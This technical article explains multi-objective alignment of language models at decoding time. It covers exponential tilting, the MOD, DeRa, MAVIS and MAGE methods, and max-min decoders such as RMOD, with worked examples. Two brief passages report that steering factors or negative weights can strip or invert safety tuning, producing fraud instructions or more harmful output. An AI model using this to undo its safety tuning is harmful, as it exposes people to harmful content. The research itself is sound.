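# Balancing several objectives while a language model writes: exponential tilting and weights tied to the user's preferences

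## How rewards change the next word

Multi-objective alignment at decoding time steers a language model towards several qualities at once while it writes, without changing the model. A user may want an answer that is helpful and funny, or informative and short, but these goals often conflict. In the older approach, retraining, developers score sample texts for each quality, add up the scores in chosen proportions, and adjust the model's parameters until its texts score well. Those proportions are then built into the model, so a user with different preferences needs another one. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) give the need for separate models as a reason to leave the parameters unchanged and intervene at decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text.

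### Probabilities, rewards and weights

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the response written so far. A sampling program draws one token and appends it to the prefix, and the process repeats. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

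An objective is a quality the user wants, and its reward is a number that measures how well a text or a single token serves it. The weights are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and set how much each objective counts. With a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on humour, a token with a helpfulness reward of 0.5 and a humour reward of 0 has a weighted reward of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2. The user prior is the set of weights the user states before generation starts.

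Always picking the token with the highest weighted reward would make poor text. The base model, meaning the unchanged model, is where the grammar and the sense come from, and a reward captures only a part of what makes a sentence good. Every method here therefore sets a price on departures from the base model, and measures them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / p(y) )

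Here p is the base distribution, π is the steered one, and the sum runs over all options y. Suppose the base model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and steering moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order, and swapping them in this example gives 0.51. From here on, the steered distribution always comes first.

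### The tilted distribution

Write R(y) for the weighted reward of option y, and β for the price per unit of KL divergence. The task is to choose π so that this quantity is as large as possible:

Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ p)

The solution takes three steps, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in full. First, put both terms under one sum, so that each option contributes π(y) times R(y) − β · ln(π(y)/p(y)). Next, write R(y) as β · ln exp(R(y)/β) and merge the logarithms, which turns the bracket into −β · ln[ π(y) / (p(y) · exp(R(y)/β)) ]. The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. So call its sum Z, and define

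π*(y) = p(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to maximise is now β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best choice. Exponential tilting, as statisticians call it, produces π* by multiplying each base probability by the exponential of the scaled reward and then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Take a response that has reached "The meeting was", with three candidates for the next token and the weights from above.

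| Next token | Base probability | Helpfulness reward | Humour reward | Weighted reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| unproductive | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| glacial | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

At β = 1, the tilt raises the average reward only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32, with a KL divergence of 0.01. At β = 0.2, the average reward is 0.41 and the divergence is 0.30, so the quantity to maximise is 0.41 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the unchanged base model. Always choosing "glacial" would give the full reward of 0.6, but the divergence would be 2.30, reducing the result to 0.14.

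No formula gives the right β. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain that a large β barely changes the model, while a small one makes it overfit the reward and lose coherence or go off topic. They cite summarisation experiments in which the reward kept rising as the model moved further from its starting point, but human judges liked the summaries more at first and then less.

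### Reading a reward off a tuned model

The formula also runs backwards. Take logarithms, and the reward stands alone on one side, as Rafailov, Sharma and their co-authors showed for a response y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y | x) / p(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

Anyone who has a base model and a version tuned for some reward can thus recover that reward, up to a constant, by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. In the example at β = 0.2, the three tokens had rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and their scaled log-ratios are −0.15, 0.05 and 0.25. The differences between tokens are the same, but each scaled log-ratio is lower than the reward by 0.35, which is β · ln Z.

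That constant depends on the prompt and not on the response, so a log-ratio ranks the answers to one prompt correctly but does not measure how good they are in absolute terms. This does not affect tilting, because adding the same number to the reward of every response multiplies every term by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma. The same holds for several objectives with fixed weights, because the weighted sum of their constants is also the same for every response. But a rule that compares the objectives to find which is doing worst can go wrong, because each objective has its own constant, which cannot be recovered from the log-ratio.

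Liu and colleagues applied the inversion during decoding. They multiplied the log-ratio between an aligned model and its reference model by an adjustable factor, which amounts to dividing β by that factor without retraining. When they asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model for help making a fake credit card, a factor of 0 produced instructions, a factor of 1 produced a warning against the crime, and a factor of 10 produced a refusal in broken English.

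Because MATO has no tuned models to compare, Luo and colleagues run the base model twice at each step, once with a prompt that states the objective (such as "use concise language") and once without it. They use β times the log-ratio of the two probabilities as a surrogate reward. This surrogate matches the true log-ratio reward only to the extent that the prompted model behaves like one tuned for that objective.

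### Several objectives become a product

Suppose now that each objective k has its own tuned model π_k, and that all of them started from the same base model with the same β. Substituting the log-ratio rewards into the tilted distribution gives

π*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 − Σ w_k) · Π π_k(y)^(w_k)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". As the weights sum to 1, the exponent of the base model is zero and it drops out. What remains is a weighted product of the single-objective models, and Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, built their decoder on it. In logarithms the product is a weighted sum of the models' raw scores, so it is cheap to compute once every model has run.

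In the running example, at β = 0.2, a model tuned only for helpfulness gives "long", "unproductive" and "glacial" probabilities of 0.14, 0.86 and 0.002. A model tuned only for humour gives them 0.04, 0.02 and 0.94. The weighted product of the two distributions, rescaled to sum to 1, gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which exactly matches the last column of the table. An ordinary weighted average of the same two models would give "long" only 0.08. Multiplication penalises any token that either model rates close to zero, so it raises the probability of "long", a dull word that is acceptable under both objectives.

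β has vanished from the product too, because the log-ratio reward carries a factor β and the tilt divides by it. Once the models or the prompts are given, the strength of the steering is given as well, unless the designer adds a multiplier. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, found that they often needed one. Their method predicts what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce by combining models already tuned on other rewards. When the tuned models push in unrelated directions, their log-ratios partly cancel in the average, and the mixture stays closer to the base model than a model trained on the combined reward does. For equal weights and unrelated models the multiplier that makes up for this is the square root of the number of models, so four objectives call for a doubling. This shrinkage appeared where the training recipe discarded the scale of the reward, a condition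 that breaks the assumptions behind the formula.

With the correction, the product did well on nine combined rewards built from simple text statistics such as vocabulary diversity and sentence length. Its median reward error, measured against a model trained directly on the combination, matched that of a second training run with a different random seed, although the second run came closer on six of the nine. The models had 0.6 billion parameters and wrote at most 96 tokens per answer, so the result is stronger evidence for the algebra than for the method's performance on long texts from large models.

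### When the reward belongs to the finished text

The derivation so far applies whether y is a token or a whole response. In practice, humour and helpfulness are properties of a finished answer, but the decoder has to choose each token before the answer is finished. One could tilt whole responses instead, but Z would then be a sum over every possible response, which has too many terms to compute.

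Suppose an answer can start with one of two openings, equally likely under the base model. The plain opening always leads to a finished text with a reward of 0.6. The other opening sets up a joke, which the base model finishes with a good punchline 40% of the time, for a reward of 1, and a bad one otherwise, for a reward of 0. The joke opening therefore has a lower average reward under the base model, 0.4 against 0.6. Yet tilting the complete responses at β = 0.2 gives it a probability of 75%, because the same tilt raises the chance of a good punchline after the set-up from 40% to 99%. The value of a token depends on which continuations are possible after it and on how strongly the decoder will steer the later tokens.

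In *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) give this dependence an exact form. They study code generation and similar tasks, where a verifier gives each finished text of n tokens a verdict U between 0 and 1, often just fail or pass. They maximise pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, under two constraints. The average entropy of the next-token distributions, which measures their spread, has a lower limit, and their average cross-entropy against the base model, which measures how implausible the base model finds the chosen tokens, has an upper limit.

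Their Theorem 1 runs as follows. Each constraint has a multiplier, that is, its price at the optimum. Let μ_E ≥ 0 be the multiplier of the entropy floor, and let λ ≥ 0 be the multiplier of the cross-entropy ceiling divided by n, which is the scaling that the proof uses. For μ_E > 0, set λ* = nλ/μ_E and μ* = n/μ_E. The optimal probability of token w at step t is then

q*(w | prefix) = p(w | prefix)^λ* · exp( μ* · V(w | prefix) ) / Z(prefix)

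with Z(prefix) the sum of the numerator over all tokens. If λ* > 0, this is equivalent to q* ∝ (p · exp(ηV))^(1/T), with T = 1/λ* and η = μ*/λ*. T is the familiar sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens a distribution.

V is the lookahead. The paper calls it the verifier potential and defines it by a sum over all continuations of the text after w:

V(w | prefix) = (1/μ*) · ln Σ [ (base probability of the continuation)^λ* · exp(μ* · U) ]

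In principle, one backward sweep computes V. At the last token, V equals the verdict U. At each earlier token, V follows from the values one step later, by the same formula with a sum over single tokens.

The tilt in the earlier examples is the theorem's special case T = 1. The two constraints then have equal Lagrange multipliers, and entropy and cross-entropy combine into the KL divergence, with β = 1/μ*. In the joke example at β = 0.2, V is 0.60 for the plain opening and 0.82 for the joke. Tilting by these values reproduces the earlier 75%.

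V therefore differs from the average future reward, as Papagiannis and colleagues stress. At T = 1, it approaches that average only when the tilt is weak. A decoder that tilted on plain averages would give the joke opening a probability of 27% instead of 75% at β = 0.2, and 45% instead of 48% at β = 1.

The exact sweep over continuations is infeasible for real text, because their number multiplies with every further token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an introductory text, notes that computing the ordinary average would also require playing out every possible ending. The common substitute is a value function, a model trained to estimate the final reward from the prefix. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes drawbacks of two other shortcuts. Scoring an unfinished text with a reward meant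 for finished ones gives noisy signals, while sampling several tokens ahead takes a lot of computation and gives results that vary widely. A value estimate predicts the final reward and does not grade the prefix itself, so half a joke may read badly and still have a high value. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly.

Code experiments by Papagiannis and his co-authors suggest that a decoder performs worse when it ignores what comes after the next token. A decoder with a learned estimate of eventual success and a short lookahead had the best pass rate in 16 of 18 comparisons across three models and two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval. On MBPP with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it solved 54.5% of problems within five attempts, compared with 36.7% for the best fixed temperature. On HumanEval, most of its leads were smaller than the variation between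 runs, and each benchmark's test set had only 64 problems. The decoder also intervened only at uncertain or structurally critical tokens, so lookahead may not explain the whole gain.

Hamidieh and colleagues, however, found little benefit in correcting for token-by-token decoding. Their decoder multiplies the tuned models' probabilities and rescales at each token, which gives a different distribution from multiplying whole-response probabilities and rescaling once. They derived the exact correction between the two and applied it to three combined rewards, each at two steering strengths. The distributions differed by 0.6 to 2.7 units of KL divergence per 96-token response, but the combined reward changed by at most 0.03 standard units in either direction. In all six settings, the token-by-token version was closer to the directly trained model than the corrected version was.

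Two features of that test limit how far its result generalizes. Rewards such as vocabulary diversity build up gradually along the text, so there is little to foresee, and the tuned models already take future reward into account. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proves that for an optimally tuned model, β times the log-ratio at a single token equals that token's own reward plus the change in future value it causes. A mixture of such models therefore looks ahead for each objective separately and misses only the effects of pursuing the objectives jointly. Surrogate rewards from prompts lack this guarantee because prompting does not tune the model to be optimal for any objective.

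### Who sets the weights

All of these formulas take the weights as given. Shi and his co-authors let the user choose them once, before the first token. A second approach adjusts them according to the text generated so far, giving more weight to whichever objective is faring worst at that point. MATO is a compromise between the two, with a closed-form rule that shifts weight towards neglected objectives but penalizes any departure from the user prior.

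Exponential tilting of whole responses assumes one weighted reward for the finished text, and a value function estimates future reward under those weights. If the weights change at every token, decoding no longer optimizes a single reward, and estimates made under the old weights may be misleading under the new ones. The dispute is over who sets the weights and whether they should be allowed to change while the model is still writing.

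## The case for fixed weights

A decoder with fixed weights applies the same user prior to every token. It therefore has a single target, which is to maximize the weighted reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. This target has properties that a user can rely on.

### What constant weights guarantee

Let J_k(π) be the average reward of objective k under a distribution π, minus β · KL(π ‖ p). Because the weights sum to 1, the weighted sum Σ w_k · J_k(π) equals the quantity that the tilted distribution maximises. If all weights are positive, no other distribution can improve one J_k without lowering another, because its weighted sum would then exceed the maximum. The tilted distribution therefore lies on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which improving one objective always means worsening another. Because the KL divergence is convex, every point on the front maximises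 the weighted sum for some set of weights, so a user can reach the whole front by varying the weights.

The effect of changing the weights is predictable too. Let π be optimal for the weights w, and π′ for the weights w′. Under w, π scores at least as high as π′, and under w′ it is the other way round. Adding the two inequalities gives

Σ (w_k − w′_k) · (r_k − r′_k) ≥ 0

where r_k and r′_k are the average rewards of objective k under π and π′. The KL terms cancel because both sets of weights sum to 1. With two objectives, moving weight from helpfulness to humour can never reduce the average humour reward relative to the average helpfulness reward. A rule that moves the weights during generation carries no such guarantee, since it can cancel the user's change.

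All of this applies to the exact optimum over whole responses, which practical decoders only approximate.

### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues call their fixed-weight method multi-objective decoding (MOD). It takes one tuned model per objective and needs no access to the rewards themselves. For the KL divergence it reduces to the weighted product derived earlier, but the theory covers a wider family, the f-divergences:

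D_f(π ‖ p) = Σ p(y) · f( π(y) / p(y) )

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t · ln t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = −ln t gives the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped.

The derivation starts from a model π_k that is optimal for its own reward. At the optimum, the slope of the reward term matches the slope of the penalty, so the reward is

R_k(y) = β · f′( π_k(y) / p(y) ) + constant

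where f′ is the derivative of f. Taking the weighted sum of these rewards and inverting f′ gives the best distribution for the combination:

π*(y) = p(y) · (f′)⁻¹( Σ w_k · f′( π_k(y) / p(y) ) − Z )

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The choice of divergence changes how much the mixture lowers an option's score when the models disagree about it. If two equally weighted models give an option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, then with Z left out, the KL formula scores it at 0.30, their geometric mean, and the swapped KL scores it at 0.18, their harmonic mean.

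For most divergences Z sits inside the inverse function, where a final rescaling cannot remove it, and for whole responses it is infeasible to compute. Shi and his co-authors avoid computing Z by looking instead for the response with the highest base-model probability among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. Their key theorem shows that the response with the highest score under the formula without Z solves this problem for some threshold. If another response had at least as much weighted reward and a higher base probability, its score would also be higher, because (f′)⁻¹ is increasing. The user does not choose the threshold, which is the weighted reward of the winning response. The method also yields a single best response rather than a distribution to sample from.

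The last step replaces the search over responses with a search over tokens. At each position, the decoder scores every possible next token by the same formula and keeps the best one. The algorithm can keep several candidate prefixes at once, but in the main experiments it kept only one.

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), the method of Liu and colleagues, is the same product with only two factors, the base model p and one aligned model π. It computes p^(1 − a) · π^a, where a is adjustable. MOD has become a baseline for later methods, including MATO and RMOD, a decoder that favours the worst-served objective. In the MATO paper, the reference number for MOD points to the DeRa paper by mistake.

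### What the token-by-token version misses

A two-token response is enough to show the approximation error. Two equally weighted models each give A and B a probability of 0.5 as the first token. After A, one model gives the two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After B, both give 0.5 and 0.5.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Product over whole responses | Token-by-token product |
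|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then token 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| A, then token 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| B, then token 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| B, then token 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

Before rescaling, each response that starts with A has a whole-response score of √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15, and each one that starts with B has 0.25. The four scores sum to 0.8, so A gets 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. The token-by-token product gives A 0.5, because the models agree on the first token and disagree only on the second. The second-token scores sum to 0.6 after A and 1 after B, but rescaling at each token discards these sums. Multiplying the first-token probabilities by 0.6 and 1 and then rescaling would give the correct 0.375.

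If the base model assigns equal probability to all four responses and β is 1, the error lowers the weighted reward minus KL penalty by only 0.03. Greedy search can lose more. The options for the first token tie, and choosing A leads to a final score of 0.15 when 0.25 was available. Keeping two candidates would have found the better response.

### When no combination can work

Every tuned model has to retain information about responses it would rarely give, because the best compromise is often one of them. Shi and co-authors illustrate this with four responses and no penalty for departing from the base model. Response 1 scores 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, and response 2 scores the reverse. One of the other two responses scores 0.5 under both rewards, and the other scores 0 under both. The model tuned for the first reward always gives response 1, and the model tuned for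 the second always gives response 2. With equal weights, the best choice is the response that scores 0.5 under both rewards, but it can't be distinguished from the one that scores 0 using the two tuned models.

Their Theorem 3 generalises the example to divergences without a barrier, such as total variation and the chi-squared divergence. Without a barrier, the slope f′ stays finite as a response's probability falls to zero. For any method that uses only the base model, the tuned models and the weights, and for any number C, there are then rewards for which the method falls short of the best achievable result by at least C. A barrier is therefore necessary. Shi and colleagues add in their slides that it is also sufficient if f is smooth and strongly convex. The KL divergence has a barrier, so a tuned model gives some probability to every response that is possible under the base model, and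 that probability, however small, still encodes the response's reward. Developers added the KL penalty to keep models from degenerating, but it also makes the models combinable.

Real tuned models are not exactly optimal. Suppose their log-probabilities differ from those of the ideal models by at most L on every response. Suppose also that the KL divergence from the base model to each tuned or ideal model, with the base model first this time, is at most C. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss, in units of β, is then at most 2 · exp(C) · L. With L = 0.1, this bound is 0.54 when C = 1 but about 4,400 when C = 10, so it is informative only for models that have stayed close to the base.

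### MOD's results in 2024

The main alternative at the time was parameter averaging, or rewarded soups, which merges the tuned models into one by taking a weighted average of their parameters. It takes less compute because only one model has to run, but Shi and his co-authors prove that the best model for a mixture of rewards may be one that averaging cannot produce. They also show that flipping the signs of two sets of matrices in a model's last attention layers leaves its output unchanged, because the flips cancel, but makes the results noticeably worse when the model is averaged with another. MOD combines the models' outputs, so the flip does not affect it.

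The paper's largest test of weights used copies of Llama-2 7B tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Selected results show how the rewards change with the weights.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humour) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
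| 0, 0, 1 | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.60 | −0.84 | −0.04 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.99 | −0.26 | 0.36 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

At equal weights, MOD's combined reward was 0.44, 12.8% higher than the 0.39 for parameter averaging. MOD scored higher at seven of the ten mixed settings, and helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or more in all three where it scored lower. With two objectives, MOD generally did better than a model retrained for each set of weights when summarising Reddit posts, but worse when balancing harmlessness and humour.

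Another experiment combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one tuned on general feedback. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the mixture beat the coding model on every measure. The coding score rose from 41.7 to 45.1, the school mathematics score rose from 33 to 44, and toxicity fell from 5 to 0.58. With equal weights, however, the coding score was 22, lower than any of the three models scored alone. The optimality proof does not apply here, because it assumes that all models started from the same base, and models of different sizes cannot have done so.

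These gains are hard to assess. The PPO experiments used the same reward models for tuning and evaluation, so the scores may partly reflect overfitting to them. Because MOD gives no distribution to sample from, Shi and his co-authors could not measure its KL divergence from the base model, and instead offered sample texts as evidence that it had not moved far from that model. The formula also allows negative weights. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, so anyone who controls the weights can use a safety-tuned model to make the output more harmful.

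### Small value models as guides

MOD has to run every tuned model at every token. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single large model and trains one small value function per objective. At each step, the base model proposes its most probable next tokens. Each value function then scores the prefix with each candidate appended, and the decoder tilts the base probabilities by the weighted sum Σ w_k · V_k. Adding an objective requires training only one new value function.

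The difficulty is in training these functions. If they learn from texts that the base model wrote without steering, they undervalue openings that lead to good endings only with steering, such as the setup of a joke whose punchline the base model usually misses. MAVIS therefore trains in rounds. In the first, the base model continues each partial response in several ways, a reward model scores the finished texts, and the average score becomes the training target for the partial response. In the next round, the steered model writes the continuations. This produces good endings more often, which raises the value estimates for their openings. With Llama-2 7B, training took four rounds for helpfulness, three for harmlessness and two for humour. A theorem guarantees that no round lowers the value of any choice, but it assumes exact values and an endless, discounted sequence of decisions. The actual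 value functions are learned estimates for texts of limited length.

Even perfect value functions would not make the method exact, because each one is computed as if the decoder would pursue only that objective. In the two-token example, with a uniform base model and β = 1, A and B both have a value of zero under each objective, since after A, a decoder pursuing either objective alone could still favour the token that scores higher on it. The weighted sum is then zero for both, so A again gets a probability of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.375.

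MAVIS reached a better Pareto front than MOD or parameter averaging on both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. On single objectives, it had a higher average reward than PPO in eight of ten cases, usually at a similar or lower KL divergence. For humour on the smaller model, it scored 2.38 at a divergence of 3.8, while PPO scored 2.36 at 10.4. When helpfulness and harmlessness were weighted equally, a language model judge preferred MAVIS's answers to MOD's in 56.5% of comparisons on the smaller model and 59.5% on the larger. On the smaller model, the judge preferred MOODPO, a model trained to read the weights from its prompt, to MAVIS in 64.5% of comparisons. But according to Carleton and colleagues, MOODPO responded far less reliably to changes in the weights.

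The test favoured MAVIS in one respect, because Carleton and his co-authors kept adding training rounds until MAVIS's average reward on the test prompts exceeded that of the baselines at a similar or lower KL divergence. Its lead on single objectives therefore partly reflects when they stopped training. The test also used only 100 prompts, so a preference of 56.5% is weak evidence. Training took a moderate amount of compute. For two summarisation objectives on the larger model, it used 19.3 GPU-hours, compared with just under 17 for tuning with PPO.

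### A base model for each user prior

MAVIS steers the same base model for every user. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a limitation, because a value function can only reweight the tokens that the base model offers. The researchers tested this on summaries, where quality competes with faithfulness to the source. With each of three fixed base models, varying the strength of the guidance kept the results in a small cluster. Building a new base model for each set of weights spread the results along a wider and better front.

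Their method, MAGE, builds that base model by averaging the parameters of several models. Before averaging, it trains each model on a mixture of rewards with one dominant, for example 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6, instead of on a single reward. In a toy problem with two parameters and two equally weighted quadratic rewards, the exact solution is (2, −0.6). Averaging the two single-reward solutions gives (2, 0), while averaging the two mixed-reward solutions gives (2, −0.58), which is much closer.

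The averaging coefficients must then reproduce the user's weights. A user who wants 0.6/0.4 gets the first model unchanged, and one who wants 0.5/0.5 gets the plain average. A preference of 0.8/0.2 lies beyond both models and needs coefficients of 2 and −1, which extrapolate beyond what the training covered. In a second stage, MAGE saves memory by averaging the parameters of the value functions into a single guide. Xie and colleagues report that this gave better control than averaging the predictions of separate value functions. Both the base model and the guide depend on the user's weights, which stay constant once generation starts.

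MAVIS casts some doubt on the diagnosis. It also steered a fixed base model between summary quality and faithfulness, yet its front extended beyond those of MOD and parameter averaging. The value function that Xie and his co-authors define averages over continuations by the reference model, a weakness that the training rounds in MAVIS address. Their narrow clusters may therefore be due as much to the value function as to the base model, although the two groups trained their models differently and neither tested the other's method.

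### Equal weights, unequal results

A user who sets equal weights may expect equal results on every objective, but fixed weights do not provide this, because one objective may be easier to satisfy than another or conflict less with the rest. MOD's three-objective results show the difference when each reward is put on a scale where 0% is the lowest score among the three single-objective models and 100% is the highest. At equal weights, harmlessness reached 60% and humour 53%, but helpfulness reached only 36%.

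Defenders of fixed weights can reply that users are meant to adjust the weights, which were never meant to guarantee particular results. A user who finds the answers unhelpful can raise the weight on helpfulness and try again. In the same experiment, moving from equal weights to 0.4 for helpfulness, 0.2 for harmlessness and 0.4 for humour raised helpfulness to 48% and humour to 65% and left harmlessness at 45%, so the lowest of the three scores rose from 36% to 45%. The user knowingly chose to put less weight on harmlessness, rather than leaving that choice to a hidden rule.

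This works best when somebody reads the output and has time to ask again, which an automated pipeline may not allow. It also works better for averages than for single responses. The percentages come from about 2,000 prompts, and weights that balance the objectives overall can still give too little of one in a particular response, because a question about tax law leaves less room for humour than a request for a wedding toast. The user sees the imbalance only after the response is finished, whereas a decoder that tracks the rewards could adjust while it is still writing.

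## The case for the worst-served objective

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), a decoder of this kind, appeared in March 2025. Every few tokens, it recomputes the weights and shifts them towards the objective with the lowest expected reward. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for this in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. Developers often don't know the right weights, and some objectives, such as safety, should never be sacrificed. A weighted sum allows that sacrifice whenever the gain on the other objectives is large enough.

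RMOD maximises the lowest reward. The weighted reward cannot be smaller than the lowest reward, whatever the right weights are, so raising the lowest reward raises the minimum that any user can expect.

### Max-min rules in training

The idea came from training, where it applied to groups of people. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) took it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should maximise the utility of its worst-off member. Ordinary training fits one reward model to everybody's judgements, so the majority dominates the result. Their main theorem puts a lower bound on what a group loses from this, and the bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. In one of their tests, with ten majority users for every minority user, a single reward model correctly predicted the majority's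 choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42%, which is worse than guessing.

MaxMin-RLHF sorts annotators into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting the models and repeating. Training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the language model on that group's reward. Chakraborty and his co-authors tested this on Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators and judging the answers. For one pair of groups, the trained model beat the base model in 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons. A model trained on a single reward, fitted to data with a ten-to-one majority, did so in 55.1% of comparisons for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

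Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, gave every group a weight and adjusted the weights gradually, instead of choosing a single group. After each training example, their algorithm multiplies the weight of that example's group by the exponential of the example's scaled loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1, so groups with a high cumulative loss gain influence. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The algorithm raised the weights of the two countries the model had served worst, and the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed. Two of the researchers, Ramesh and Ilija Bogunovic, later worked on RMOD.

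Ramesh and colleagues also concede that a max-min objective "might be overly conservative" and could lower average performance. They offer a parameter that balances worst-case and average performance, but leave open how to set it. They see no significant advantage for the max-min objective over standard training when the groups are of similar size and difficulty.

The case for max-min changes when it is applied to objectives instead of people. Members of a minority have a claim to good service, and better service for the majority does not compensate them. Objectives such as humour and conciseness have no such claim, and an answer without humour does not wrong a user who didn't want any. For objectives, the argument has to rest on the two reasons that Son and his co-authors give, which are unknown weights and the special status of objectives such as safety.

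### The game over one block

RMOD writes in blocks of B tokens. Let z be a possible next block, p(z) its probability under the base model, and V_k(z) the expected final reward for objective k if the response continues with z. If the decoder draws the block from a distribution π, the expected reward for objective k is V_k(π) = Σ π(z) · V_k(z). RMOD looks for the solution to

max over π, min over w: Σ w_k · V_k(π) − β · KL(π ‖ p)

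The minimum runs over all sets of weights. A weighted average is smallest when all the weight is on its smallest term, so the inner minimum is the expected reward of the worst-served objective minus the penalty. The weights turn the problem into a game between two players, in which one chooses the distribution and the other chooses the weights that give that distribution the lowest value.

In most games it matters who moves first. Here it does not, because the expression is linear in the weights and concave in π. Under these conditions the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 and Maurice Sion later generalised, allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. That is useful because the maximum over π for given weights is already known. It is the tilted distribution, and the quantity it achieves is β · ln Z(w), with

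Z(w) = Σ p(z) · exp( Σ w_k · V_k(z) / β )

We then need to find the weights that minimize Z(w). This function is convex, so a downhill search won't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global, and there is only one unknown per objective. There is generally no formula for the minimizing weights, so a program has to approach them step by step. These weights and their tilted distribution form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

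For a single block, the max-min distribution is therefore the one a fixed-weight decoder would produce with these weights. Similarly, for training, *MPO* (2025) treats MaxMin-RLHF as a generalisation of fixed-weight training that also minimises over the weights. Both approaches use the same formula, but max-min finds the weights by minimisation instead of taking them as given.

Son and colleagues prove in an appendix that, at the optimal weights, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected reward. An objective can have zero weight only if its expected reward is at least as high as theirs. The proof uses the slope of β · ln Z(w) with respect to w_k, which is V_k(π), the expected reward of objective k under the tilted distribution. If two objectives with positive weight had different expected rewards, moving some weight from the higher one to the lower one would reduce Z, so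 the weights could not have been optimal.

### An example with two blocks

Suppose the base model is equally likely to continue with block A or block B. Block A has a value of 2 for the first objective and 0 for the second, while B has 0 and 1. Let β be 1, and write w for the weight on the first objective. Then

Z(w) = 0.5 · exp(2w) + 0.5 · exp(1 − w)

The slope is zero when 2 · exp(2w) = exp(1 − w), so w = (1 − ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.10. The weights are about 0.10 and 0.90, and the tilted distribution gives A probability 1/3 and B probability 2/3.

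| Rule | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected reward, objective 1 | Expected reward, objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Tilted, equal weights | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Tilted, max-min weights | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top-scoring block, max-min weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Equal weights raise the first objective by pushing the second below the base model's level. RMOD is meant to prevent this, and the max-min weights do prevent it. However, they lower the average of the two rewards to 0.67, compared with 0.81 for equal weights and 0.75 for the base model.

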